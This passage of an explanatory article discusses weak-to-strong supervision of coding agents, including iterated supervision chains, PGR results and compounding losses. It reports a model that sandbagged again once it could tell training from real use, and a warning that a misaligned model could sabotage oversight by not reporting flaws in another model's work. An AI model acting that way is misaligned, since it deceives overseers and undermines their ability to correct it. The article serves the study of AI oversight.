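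The table's last row shows a serious limit: a model that could tell training from real use learned to answer correctly in training, then went back to sandbagging afterwards. A coding agent may be able to recognise an artificial repository or a test harness, so developers would have to make training and real use look the same. The tasks were also short, whereas an agent working in a repository has many more chances to do something subtly wrong.

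### The case for optimism

One reason to still expect weak supervision of code to work is that checking code can be easier than writing it, especially when the supervisor has a failing input. But rewarding approval doesn't train the student to provide one, and a correct output doesn't prove that a program has no bugs. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person couldn't reliably judge whether that code is safe to run.

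Another reason is that test results don't depend on either model's judgment. But a weak supervisor isn't needed where tests can show whether a program is correct. It matters for what the tests miss, such as a security flaw nobody thought to test for. Tests are also less independent when the student or a related model writes them.

The most ambitious argument is that people could supervise a vastly superior model indirectly, by supervising a slightly better model that supervises the next, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested such a chain on chess puzzles, with two intermediate-sized models between the supervisor and the final student. Several small steps recovered more of the performance gap than one large step, especially for the largest students.

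The method suited chess because students did well when the size gap between supervisor and student was small and badly when it was large. It brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. On that last task, PGR almost never exceeded 20% even when the supervisor was close to the student in size, so shorter steps could not help much. EleutherAI tried a related method, in which a trained student relabelled its training data for a fresh copy of itself, and found no consistent benefit after two rounds.

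Losses could also build up over a chain of models. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on a habit such as reporting security risks to the user. The chance that the habit survives ten generations is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. People could check the first model's reports against their own judgement, but later in the chain they would depend on the models' reports. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could sabotage such a scheme just by not reporting the problems it finds in another model's work.
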